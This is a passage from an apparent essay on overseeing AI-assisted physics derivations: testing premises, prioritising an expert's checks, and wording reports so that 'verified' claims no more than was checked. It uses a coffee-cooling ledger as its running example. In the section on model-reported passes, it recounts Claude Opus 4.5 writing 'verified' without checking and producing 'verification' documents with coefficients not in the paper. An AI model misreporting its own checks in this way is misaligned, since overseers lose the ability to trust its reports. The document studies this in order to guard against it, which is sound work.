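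A checker can test whether a proof needs a premise by deleting the premise and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, it doesn't need the premise, and the conclusion may be weaker than it looks. Medvedev and colleagues cite *Autoformalizing Argumentative Material Inferences* (2026), in which Quan, Gubelmann and Freitas make an argument's missing assumptions explicit and test whether the proof depends on the premise it is supposed to use. *SemantEq* (2026) applies a similar rule. It compares two formal statements by proving one from the other, and rejects the proof if any part neither uses nor mentions the starting statement.

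If a proof fails when a premise is removed, the premise may still be unnecessary, because another proof might work without it. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) reports a proof that depended on an axiom only because an automatic simplification step happened to use it. Showing that a premise is necessary requires a countermodel, a case where all the other premises hold but the conclusion fails. In the coffee example, an open cup is a countermodel because it can satisfy every premise except A7 and still cool at a different rate.

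Two variations catch other faults. Deleting every premise except a suspicious one shows whether that premise is the conclusion in disguise, because the result still follows if it is. Replacing the conclusion with a meaningless symbol reveals contradictory premises, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* found such a contradiction in a statement about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The premises listed all the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing real part, but the source orders them by distance from the origin. The real parts get arbitrarily close to zero, so no zero can come first, just as the numbers 1, ½, ⅓ and so on have no smallest member. Every model that judged the translation accepted it, and the proof compiled.

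Checking the premises against a known correct case can show that something satisfies them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a formalized result in geometry, acknowledges that its definitions might describe no geometric object, which would make its main theorems empty. Constructing a standard example in Lean would rule this out, but the project has not done so.

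This test is worth repeating after every repair. When Douglas tightened H5, the new version required a symmetry that the SU(2) theory does not have. The repaired H6, as printed in Douglas's appendix, has a similar fault. It requires each coefficient to be differentiable at every value of a, including zero, and also to scale as 1/a², 1/a⁶ and so on. Only a coefficient that is zero everywhere can meet both requirements, so the definition excludes the instanton corrections that the real solution contains. Requiring differentiability only away from a = 0 would remove the conflict. The SU(2) uniqueness theorem is unaffected because it uses only a qualitative part of H6, but the unfinished SU(N) version uses the printed definition as a hypothesis.

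Wrong cases are most useful for testing premises when they are nearly right. In the SU(2) proof, the correct formula relating the coupling to u is 2Λ²/(u + Λ²). Douglas also tried 4Λ⁴/(u + Λ²)², which meets every requirement except that the value 1 must not occur at an ordinary point. It equals 1 at u = −3Λ², so that requirement is needed to rule it out. In another part of the project, a matrix of the wrong type satisfied every property that the proofs used but contradicted the physics. Douglas then added the property that defines the right type, even though no proof had needed it.

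Here are the four tests applied to A7:

| Test | Result for A7, constant heat loss per degree |
|---|---|
| Does something trivial satisfy it? | No, provided that one G has to serve at every temperature. |
| Does the proof work without it? | No. If G changes, the exponential formula no longer follows. |
| Does a known correct case satisfy it? | Approximately: a cup with a lid that stops evaporation. |
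| Does a known wrong case violate it? | Yes. In Condoret's open cup, G fell by more than a third. |

A7 passes all four tests but is false of an open cup. The tests show that a premise has content and that the proof uses it. Checking whether the premise is true of the cup on the table requires measurement.

### The case for formalizing physics, and its limits

Krippendorf and colleagues argue that formalization is a necessary part of trusting AI-assisted physics because it forces people to write down the conditions for each step and relieves experts of checking every line by hand. They also argue that it makes results reusable and can establish facts about whole classes of models, which no number of examples can do. They are not neutral, since Tooby-Smith developed the library that became Physlib and Sarra works at Axiomatic AI, the company behind AxQM. But they describe the limits of formalization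 at length. No kernel can check whether a definition is the right one, and AI systems remain worse at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. People who receive a compiled proof within minutes also feel little pressure to read it, which makes the problem worse. In subjects poorly suited to logic, such as history, they think a formal proof could do harm by making a claim seem more trustworthy than it is.

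They see two reasons to trust a definition, which are review by someone other than its author and reuse, because a wrong definition should eventually make some expected theorem fail. Yin and colleagues rely partly on reuse. For the median textbook item in their library, 84 per cent of the definitions and results behind it are also used by at least one other item. Reuse is evidence that a definition is right, but Douglas's wrong matrix had passed every use the proofs made of it. Reuse tests only the properties that somebody needed, so it works best together with deliberate attempts to break the definition.

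Mechanical tests let through fewer wrong premises than a model's judgment does, but they give an overseer many more correct ones to recheck. On 471 statements about special functions, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. The combined checks in *Beyond LLM Judge* accepted 105, of which five were wrong, but they also flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5.

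The strongest argument for formalization is that it leaves a person less to judge, as it did in the experiments of Medvedev and colleagues. But a reviewer can still make a bad decision about a short list, as the reviewer who approved A7 did.

Approximate premises are a common difficulty in physics, and Krippendorf and colleagues suggest stating explicit bounds on the error. For the coffee, the claim that G is constant could be replaced with the premise that G for the Claude agent's cup always lies between 0.25 and 0.40 watts per degree, the range that Condoret's measurements gave for a different cup. The time to reach 60 °C then lies between about 24 and 39 minutes, however G varies within that range. This premise is less precise than A7, but it still rules out values of G outside the range, it can be tested with a thermometer and a balance, and evaporation alone does not make it false.

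## Choosing what the expert should check first

An expert with an hour to spare cannot measure the cup, reread every cited theorem and rerun every script. Somebody has to choose, and it makes sense to start with the entries where a minute of the expert's time is likely to prevent the most harm:

priority = p × d × h / m

- p is the chance that the entry is wrong.
- d is the chance that the expert would notice, if it is wrong.
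- h is the harm if the error stands.
- m is the number of minutes the expert needs to check it.

The factor d is easy to forget. If nobody could spot an error by reading the entry, it needs to be checked with a measurement or a second program, no matter how doubtful and important it is.

Without h, the rule is a standard result in search theory. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a search for one object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has a known probability of holding the object, a search time, and a known chance that a search finds the object if it is there. The searcher finds the object fastest on average by always looking next in the box where the probability times the detection chance, divided by the search time, is highest. Blackwell and Black solved this problem independently, Black in 1965. A ledger may contain several errors or none,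 and some errors matter more than others, so the theorem makes the rule plausible for a ledger but doesn't prove that it is the best one.

### Three entries from the coffee ledger

The table applies the rule to three premises, using invented values of p, d and m. The harm is the change in the cooling time, calculated later. No real cup loses exactly zero heat through its base, so "wrong" here means that the suspected error is closer to the truth than the entry is.

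| Entry | Suspected error | p (invented) | d (invented) | h, in minutes of cooling time | m (invented) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6: no heat leaves through the base | The base loses heat as the side does | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 2 | 0.70 |
| A1: the room is at 20 °C | The room is at 25 °C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| A7: constant heat loss per degree | The loss per degree falls by a third | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.38 |

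A7 is the most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm, but the rule ranks it last because checking it takes ten minutes. That is fine if the expert has 13 minutes and can check all three. If the expert has exactly ten, the rule works poorly. Checking A6 and A1 first takes three minutes and prevents an expected 2.0 minutes of error, but leaves too little time for A7. Checking A7 alone would prevent an expected 3.8 minutes. When the session is short and a few of the checks are long, it is better to compare whole combinations of checks.

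An expert who checks an entry and finds nothing should lower its p. If the expert never reports an error that isn't there, the new value is

p(new) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For A6 this gives 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17, and the priority drops to 0.29. A second look at A6 should therefore wait until after A7. Lidbetter's model treats repeated looks as independent, but someone rereading a line will probably miss the same thing again, so a second look should be given a lower d or done by a different person.

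### Guesses and linked errors

Raising p for A1 from 0.30 to 0.35 lifts its priority to 0.76 and puts it ahead of A6, but nobody can estimate the chance of a warm room that precisely from a ledger. If each of the four inputs could be off by a factor of 1.5, the priority could be off by a factor of five. The rule can therefore distinguish a score of 5 from 0.05, but not 0.70 from 0.65.

Estimates that are right on average may still not help the expert choose what to check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study how to combine a cheap, fallible check with an expensive one. They call the fallible check calibrated if its scores match the actual success rates, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. A check that gave every answer the same score, equal to the overall success rate, would be calibrated but useless for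 deciding what to look at. A model that puts p at 0.1 for every ledger entry has the same defect. To be useful, the check also has to be sharp, meaning its scores are often close to 0 or 1.

The rule also treats each entry separately, but errors can be linked, and linked entries should go to the expert together. If one model took A6 and A7 from the same simplified textbook problem, finding a mistake in one is a reason to raise p for the other. Errors can also offset each other. Suppose the base does lose heat and the room is at 25 °C. The true time is 19.1 minutes, so the ledger's figure of 22.3 is 3.1 minutes too long. An expert who corrects only the room temperature moves the answer to 24.6 minutes, which is 5.5 minutes too long.

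### Estimating harm by changing a premise

To estimate the harm from an error, change the premise and recalculate the result. For the Claude agent's cup, with C ≈ 1,047 J per degree and G ≈ 0.438 W per degree, the starting point is

t = (1,047/0.438) ln(7/4) seconds ≈ 22.3 minutes

The next table changes one entry at a time.

| Entry | New value | Time, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.3 | |
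| A1 | Room at 25 °C | 24.6 | +2.4 |
| A3 | Radius 5 cm, same volume | 21.9 | −0.4 |
| A5 | A 300-gram ceramic mug stores heat and starts at 90 °C | 28.0 | +5.7 |
| A6 | Base loses heat as the side does | 17.3 | −5.0 |
| A7 | 20 W per m² per degree | 27.8 | +5.6 |
| A7 | 30 W per m² per degree | 18.6 | −3.7 |

The size of each change matters as much as the method. In its *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025), DESNZ, the UK government's energy department, suggests changing uncertain inputs by 5, 10 and 20 per cent in each direction as a general guideline. This works for the heat-loss coefficient but not for A6, which sets the heat loss through the base to zero, because 20 per cent of zero is zero. For the room temperature, the size of the change depends arbitrarily on the unit, since 20 per cent of 20 °C is 4 degrees but 20 per cent of the same temperature in kelvins is 59 degrees.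 It is safer to vary each input over a range that is plausible for the actual cup and room.

Testing an assumption with a small change can also miss a large effect. A wider cup has a larger top surface and a smaller side surface, and for this volume the two changes nearly cancel around a radius of 4.3 cm. Changing the radius by 10 per cent therefore makes little difference to the cooling time, but a cup with a radius of 3 cm cools in 20.0 minutes.

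How much harm an error does depends on the decision, and minutes of error only approximate it. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the coffee will still be above 60 °C after a 20-minute meeting. According to the ledger, it will. The suspected error in A1 (a room at 25 °C) is harmless by itself here because it leaves that answer unchanged, but the one in A6 (heat loss through the base) reverses it.

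### Premises without a number

DESNZ distinguishes toolkits from models. If a toolkit's data and formulas are correct, its output is fit for purpose. A model's output may be unfit even when its data and formulas are correct, because a model simplifies reality and the simplification can be wrong. Changing the coefficient in A7 from 25 to 30 keeps one such simplification, that heat loss per degree is constant.

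The remedy is to replace the law with a rival and solve again. Suppose G is 0.438 at 90 °C and falls in proportion to the coffee's Celsius temperature, so that it is a third lower at 60 °C. This is a gentler fall than Condoret measured in an open cup. The equation becomes

C dT/dt = −0.438 (T/90)(T − 20)

and its solution reaches 60 °C at t = 4.5 (C/0.438) ln(7/6), or 27.6 minutes. That is the source of the 5.3 minutes of harm for A7. But if 0.438 is the value at 60 °C, and G is higher when the coffee is hotter, the time is 18.4 minutes. Even the direction of the error depends on which temperature the agent's coefficient describes, and the expert should ask about that first.

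If A2 fails, the coffee does not have one temperature throughout, so there is no single cooling time to compare with 22.3 minutes. An entry like this has no h in minutes, and leaving h blank would put it at the bottom of the list. Someone has to rank it by judgment, and it belongs near the top if its failure would leave the result without a clear meaning.

### Entries that many results use

An error harms every result that depends on it, so h should be the total harm across those results. The dependency graph shows which results to include. Suppose the overseer also wants cooling times for an espresso cup and a teapot. An error in A3 affects only the original cup, but an error in D1, the cooling equation, affects all three, so D1 may deserve a check even if its p is low.

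However, counting dependents is not enough, because the count can only contribute to h. Most theorems in Lean's mathematical library depend on the axiom Classical.choice, but an expert who started there would waste time, because p is close to zero for most purposes.

### How government analysts score assumptions

UK government analysts already keep ledgers of this kind. In one template, *Assumptions and caveats log*, they rate each assumption red, amber or green for quality and again for impact, using Home Office definitions. A red quality rating means there is little supporting evidence, possibly only an opinion, and a red impact rating means that changing the assumption would drastically affect the output. In *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function treats risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how much effect it would have. When time is short, the Function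 tells analysts to deal with the greatest risks first and to inform whoever commissioned the work about the rest.

These ratings correspond to p and h. An expert needs a ranking of checks, but the ratings rank only risks because they omit whether a reviewer could detect the error and how long that would take. Their advantage is that people can assign a colour without pretending to know a probability.

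There are also too few colours to rank many assumptions. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft, adds fields for an assumption's numerical value, its range and the other assumptions it depends on. The accompanying *Sample assumptions log* lists eleven assumptions about university dropout data, and eight of them score "high" for risk, so a reviewer can't tell from the scores where to start. Only one of the eleven has a numerical value. The assumption that every UK university reports its data to the national statistics agency supports all ten others, directly or indirectly, but scores only "medium". Assumptions 9 and 10 depend on each other, a circularity that tracing software would report. The sample is a teaching example, so it is weak evidence of how departments score real assumptions, but it shows why someone should calculate dependencies before assigning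 scores.

### Where errors have turned up

Evidence about past errors can improve the estimate of p. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, the auditors traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. They could not count grader errors on two of the benchmarks.

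One question about the lowest energy of a magnetic model was faulty because it didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. In another case, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

The audit suggests that when a check reports a failure, the expert should first ask whether the question has a unique answer and whether the check itself works. The audit doesn't show how often accepted derivations are wrong, because on four of the benchmarks Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. An overseer mostly sees derivations marked right.

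Their account of the remaining failures is more useful for choosing entries. They examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts after the corrections, and found three recurring patterns, without counting them:

- The model answered a related question. Asked for the sum of three factors, it found all three correctly (48, 16 and 128) and then added their reciprocals.
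- It overlooked a case that the question allowed. It accepted that a material was superconducting, although the question included the limit in which electrons cannot move between sites.
- It used a valid result where that result did not apply. It treated the landing points of an exploded projectile's fragments as if all the fragments had landed at once.

None of these is a mistake in algebra, so the expert should first check the final statement, the side conditions and the conditions of cited results.

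*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* reports the proportions of a different set of failures. The study tested 39 models on 75 quantum field theory problems and used a language model to classify the wrong answers.

| Type of failure | Higher-scoring half of models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation error | 21.6% | 18.6% |
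| Familiar result used in place of the correct one | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Requested answer not given in the requested form | 31.5% | 20.8% |

The last row includes correct answers that only lacked a required box around them. Without that row, the stronger models' failures divide almost evenly among the other three types. These models make few conceptual errors mainly because they seldom fail. When one does fail, an expert has no good reason to assume that the concepts are sound. Software can recheck the calculations, so the expert's time is better spent on concepts and on familiar formulas that may not fit the problem.

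The same study found that, on average, 7.2 per cent of correct final answers did not follow from the working shown. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that implied a constant value of 2, then gave the correct formula, which is not constant, citing "careful sign tracking" and unnamed references. A model cannot recall a new result as it can the answer to a textbook problem, so a step justified this way deserves a high p. The 7.2 per cent figure is rough because the judge was a language model, and its verdicts on whether the working supported the answer matched those of human experts in 73 per cent of a sample of 60 responses.

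### What the reading costs

Medvedev and colleagues provide some of the few figures on how much a person has to read. They ran two agents on four tasks each, for eight runs in total. After Lean accepted a proof, software extracted its assumptions and conclusions, and the human scientist read only those, as Lean code. If the scientist rejected them, the agent revised its work and tried again.

| Task | Agent | Lines in proof | Lines a person read | Rounds of human review |
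|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in a box | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 363 | 23 | 2 |
| Balls in a box | GPT-6.1 Sol | 289 | 24 | 2 |
| Fish in a lake | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 428 | 97 | 6 |
| Fish in a lake | GPT-6.1 Sol | 207 | 39 | 2 |
| Salt in heating water | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 329 | 41 | 5 |
| Salt in heating water | GPT-6.1 Sol | 273 | 27 | 5 |
| Cooling coffee | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 115 | 25 | 1 |
| Cooling coffee | GPT-6.1 Sol | 273 | 16 | 4 |

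The human part comes to 292 lines out of 2,277, or 13 per cent. But most runs took several rounds, and if the human part had been as long in every round as the table shows, the total would be 1,183 lines, about half the length of the proofs. A reviewer who sees only what changed since the last round would read less. Line count is also a poor measure of m, because one line stating a heat-loss law can take longer to judge than twenty lines of definitions, and the study gives no reading times.

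Eight runs can show that the procedure is workable and that the part needing human judgment can be short, but not how well people judge that part. Medvedev and colleagues did not plant false assumptions to see whether the scientist would catch them, so the study gives no estimate of d. Two approved answers can also disagree. For the lake, the Claude agent's central estimate was about 5,900 fish, while the GPT agent's was about 3,400, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,400. The agents made different assumptions about how surveys relate to the real population, and a reviewer who saw only one answer would not have known how much depended on them.

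### Who should do the ranking

In the system built by Morgensztern and colleagues, the main solver selects the steps pivotal enough for individual review. It has the most information about the derivation and may well identify which step was difficult. But it will not rank an assumption highly if it has not detected that it made one, so the same oversight can cause an error and keep it off the list. The system's second verifier reduces this risk by making its own spot checks.

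The AQuA Book requires the person who assures an analysis to be separate from the analyst, though the analyst should still run checks. A physics ledger can divide the work of ranking in the same way. A person or model that did not write the derivation estimates p. The expert estimates d and m, since both depend on the expert's skills. Software recalculates the result to measure the effect of each error, and the overseer decides how much that effect matters. The solver can nominate entries but should not be able to remove any.

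### Checking some entries at random

If experts skip entries that are ranked low or have already passed a check, nobody learns how often those entries are wrong. A reviewer had approved A5, the assumption that the mug stores no heat, but it produces the largest change in the table of coffee times.

Kiyani and colleagues build random checks into their method. When the quick check is confident, the system usually accepts or rejects the answer without further review, but occasionally sends it to the thorough check at random. It then uses the result to adjust its thresholds, giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. Similarly, if an expert checks a random tenth of the low-ranked entries, each error found represents about ten errors among those entries. Their experiments used mathematics problems and puzzles, and their theory assumes the thorough check is always right,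 whereas experts make mistakes.

Small samples give weak assurance. If an expert checks ten random entries and finds no errors, up to 26 per cent of the entries could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. After thirty clean checks, the limit is about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the expert notices every error. A ledger of twelve entries is too short for thirty checks, so it makes sense to pool random checks across many derivations by the same system. Similarly, a small team at the UK tax authority independently reviews a sample of its most important models. Someone other than the solver should draw the sample after the ledger is final, so that the solver cannot know which entries the expert will read.

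## Wording the report so that a pass claims no more than it covers

The overseer will probably read a one-page report, not the ledger behind it, and that page can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "Every algebraic step verified" is true of the coffee derivation, and it makes the answer of 22 minutes sound reliable. But the derivation assumes that heat loss per degree is constant (premise A7), and checking the algebra does not test that assumption. When the same problem was solved with heat loss per degree falling as the coffee cools, the answer was 27.6 minutes, and software can verify every algebraic step of that solution too. The phrase therefore gives the overseer no reason to prefer either answer.

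If errors in the premises and in the algebra are independent, then

P(derivation is sound) = P(premises hold) × P(steps are valid)

Suppose the premises have a 10 per cent chance of holding and the algebra has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Checking all the algebra and finding it correct raises the chance that the derivation is sound from 9 per cent to 10 per cent.

### How a pass lends confidence to untested premises

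Readers may treat a label as a substitute for checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations. A reference beside entry D3, which cites a uniqueness theorem, could reassure an overseer whether or not anyone had compared the theorem's conditions with the cooling equation.

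Compulsory checking does not remove the problem. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write literature reviews and stops at several points for human approval. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more. The participants were mostly software engineering students and researchers, and the study recorded their stated trust without observing whether they checked anything. Still, a person can get past a checkpoint with one click, and the record will then show human approval.

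Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, report a more favourable result for labelled materials in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, a named teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students received them with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Access to these materials was associated with 2.34 more marks out of 50, compared with the other half of the course and with the previous year's students. Each year had 85 students. No group received the same materials unchecked, so the marks do not show what the checking or the label contributed.

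Dang and Nguyen also drew on interviews and feedback from 36 students, and conclude that the label encouraged students to use the material without ending their scrutiny. The students' accounts are more mixed. One became more critical, another relaxed after seeing the label, and a third could stop fact-checking and concentrate on understanding. Relaxing was reasonable there because the assistant had checked everything. But a reader who relaxes after seeing "verified" on a partly checked derivation stops checking the parts that nobody else has checked. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become cursory, and recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when.

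Sometimes a model reports a pass without having run a check. In *vibe physics*, an article on the website of the AI company Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. The model wrote "verified" when it had not checked, and produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. The central formula was wrong because the model had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, which helped, but he found a few places where all three models had missed terms. A report should therefore take its list of passes from the checking software's records, not from the model's account of what it did.

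Readers may also assume that an item without a warning is fine. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, 1,568 online participants said which news headlines they would consider sharing. Those who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some false headlines would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2 per cent of those without one. A third group also saw "true" labels on some true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones. That group would consider sharing 26.9 per cent of the unlabelled false headlines.

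If readers think that someone examined every item, they can reasonably take a missing warning as evidence that an item passed. If a report flags only A7, for example, they could conclude that someone had examined A2, the assumption that the coffee has one temperature throughout, and found it sound.

A smaller study suggests that people can check more actively when they have the tools. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about films, the data behind it, and both automatic and manual checking tools. Fifteen began by letting AI pick out the claims to check, but few treated its selection as complete, and many used charts to test its verdicts. Two people investigated only the claims the AI selected. Both rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 throughout and marked nothing as misleading, although the article contained two misleading claims.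 Two people are too few to prove much, and everyone in the study knew it was about checking.

None of these studies tested experts reading derivations. A physicist may be harder to reassure than someone scrolling through headlines, but may also have less time for any one line of a long derivation.

A high share of passed steps can mislead even without a label. In the coffee ledger, eight of the twelve entries are closed, or 67 per cent. If someone splits the substitution in D2 into 20 lines and software passes them all, 27 of 31 entries are closed, or 87 per cent, but the same four premises are still open. The studies above do not show how often readers mistake such a percentage for the chance that the result is right, but readers have no other obvious use for it.

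### Where errors remained in verified software

Software engineers have used machine-checked proofs for longer than physicists have, and testers have looked for the errors that remained. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. They then built a toolkit that focuses its tests on the boundaries of what had been proved and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

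CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, showed a similar pattern. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and CompCert has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for wrong translations using randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 bugs in total. In CompCert they found faults in parts outside the proof, and one in the proof's description of a processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the version then under development. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to the parser, which first reads the program.

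These results are good evidence that proof works, since the proved parts held up under heavy testing. They also show that users learn little about a whole system from the word "verified". The 16-bit fault is the closest parallel to physics, because the proof was valid but its description of the processor was incomplete. But both studies cover particular programs, and they do not give an error rate for physical premises.

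### A physics paper that several models had checked

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) shows how a derivation can pass many reviews and still leave its main claim in doubt. Hsu asks whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics could be compatible with relativity. In a nonlinear version, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that governs how a system changes depends on the system's current state.

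Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, had been testing GPT-5 on one of his older papers when the model suggested a new approach. Relativity permits many ways of dividing spacetime into successive moments, and physical results should not depend on which one a physicist uses. It should therefore make no difference whether a calculation moves forward in time first at a point x and then at a distant point y, or the other way round. This gives the condition

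[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

Here H is the usual energy density and N is the added term that depends on the state. The square brackets measure whether the order of two operations matters, and δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x caused by moving forward at y. The left side must give zero for every permitted state.

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes having one model produce each step and others look for errors. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max and, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. In one calculation, Gemini and Qwen-Max first got a different answer from GPT-5 but agreed with it after several rounds. On his podcast, Hsu called agreement between models a fairly strong positive signal but no guarantee. He also checked the work himself,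 and the paper appeared in *Physics Letters B* after peer review.

In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2025) objects that the condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear. A theory is local if the law at each point depends only on what is at that point.

| Theory | Nonlinear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
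| Ordinary quantum field theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theory with a nonlocal energy term | No | No | No |
| Steven Weinberg's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if distant operations commute |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's proposal | Yes | No | No |

Distant operations commute if their order does not matter. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed more than thirty years ago that Weinberg's proposal would allow signals faster than light. In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob hold two entangled particles whose spins are opposite but not yet settled. Bob's particle obeys a law with an extra term proportional to its average spin, which is zero at first. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's now points down, so its average spin becomes −1 and the extra term switches on at once, however far away he is. Checking the commutation condition does not detect this effect, because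 the condition involves neither entanglement nor measurement.

Hsu's paper acknowledges that Weinberg's proposal meets the condition as long as distant operations commute, but argues that they will not continue to commute in a nonlinear theory. The wording of this claim gets stronger, from "no guarantee" that the property survives, to a statement that it does not, to an abstract reporting that nonlinear changes lead to a violation of the condition. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, points out that the argument shows only that the property need not survive. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, goes further and calls the central claim incorrect. In his calculation, the fields evolve under the ordinary part of the theory, distant operations still commute, and a local nonlinear term meets the condition.

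Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's proposal violates the symmetry of relativity, while Diósi holds that it keeps the symmetry but loses causality, though only when someone measures part of an entangled system. Both reject Hsu's argument that distant operations stop commuting. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) also treats as rebutted the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition, and gives locality as the deciding property.

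Kajuri also questions the starting point. Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan had shown that, with more than one dimension of space, the usual quantum description generally breaks down when one moves between arbitrary slices of spacetime. Hsu replied that this is a problem for large changes of slice, whereas his condition concerns very small ones. Kajuri relayed this to Varadarajan, who said the small changes are themselves ill-defined. Hsu then suggested that the condition might survive in a theory with finitely many degrees of freedom, which Kajuri thought plausible.

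Hsu replied to Oppenheim under Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed their proposal to prevent faster-than-light influences, but Hsu points out that it fails the new condition, so the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Hsu adds that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves study in quantum field theory. Kajuri partly agrees, and thinks the result on Kaplan and Rajendran's proposal may be the paper's most important. Hsu's reply defends the usefulness of the condition but does not fill the gap in the argument about local theories. In his February 2026 magazine article, *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu still recommends having separate models generate and verify, but warns that a persuasive conceptual error is more dangerous than a slip in calculation.

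More model reviews would probably not have helped at the time. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none found the flaw until he pointed to it. Newer models may do better. None of the critics disputes the algebra that leads to the condition, so "several models checked the equations" would have been true. The paper's acknowledgements, which state that Hsu used three models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work, are not much more specific. An overseer would have learned more from two sentences: "Nobody has proved that distant operations stop commuting. If they do commute, the condition accepts Weinberg's proposal, which allows signals faster than light."

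### Rules for wording

The Hsu case suggests a question to ask about every pass: would the check also have passed if the premise were false? Probability theory gives it an exact form:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if the premise is true) / P(pass if it is false)

The algebra checks are as likely to pass if A7 is false as if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds on A7 unchanged. A pass is evidence for a premise only if it would have been less likely had the premise been false.

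A reading of 60 °C after 22 minutes hardly supports A7's constant rate of heat loss, because a falling rate could also bring the coffee to 60 °C by then. A reading at 11 minutes is more informative. If both rates lead to 60 °C at 22 minutes, the constant rate predicts 72.9 °C at 11 minutes, and a rate that falls by a third predicts 71.4 °C. A thermometer accurate to half a degree could distinguish them.

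The report should state what each check covered, specifically enough that a reader can see what it left out. It should give every premise a status, including "unchecked", because readers may take a blank as approval. The open premises should come before the passes, so that someone who reads only the first few lines learns what the result still depends on. This order is a precaution, since none of the studies above compared different orders.

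The report should not give the derivation an overall badge, score or percentage, because any single mark would cover A7, an open premise, as well as the algebra. If a form requires an overall mark, the writer can enter "conditional on" followed by A7 and the other open premises.

| Misleading wording | Sounder wording |
|---|---|
| Every algebraic step verified. | Computer algebra confirmed D2 and D4 for positive, constant C and G. It did not test whether G is constant. |
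| 22 minutes, verified in Lean. | Lean proved a range of 18 to 35 minutes under the agent's assumptions. A separate calculation gave 22. |
| Two AI agents independently confirmed the formula. | Two agents derived the same formula. Both assumed constant heat loss per degree. |
| Reviewed by AI; no errors found. | A named model read D1 and the premises it cites, and reported no error. |
| 87 per cent of steps passed. | Four premises are open: A2, A4, A6 and A7. |

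### The coffee report, rewritten

Take again the overseer who wants to know whether the coffee will still be above 60 °C after a 20-minute meeting. A misleading report might read:

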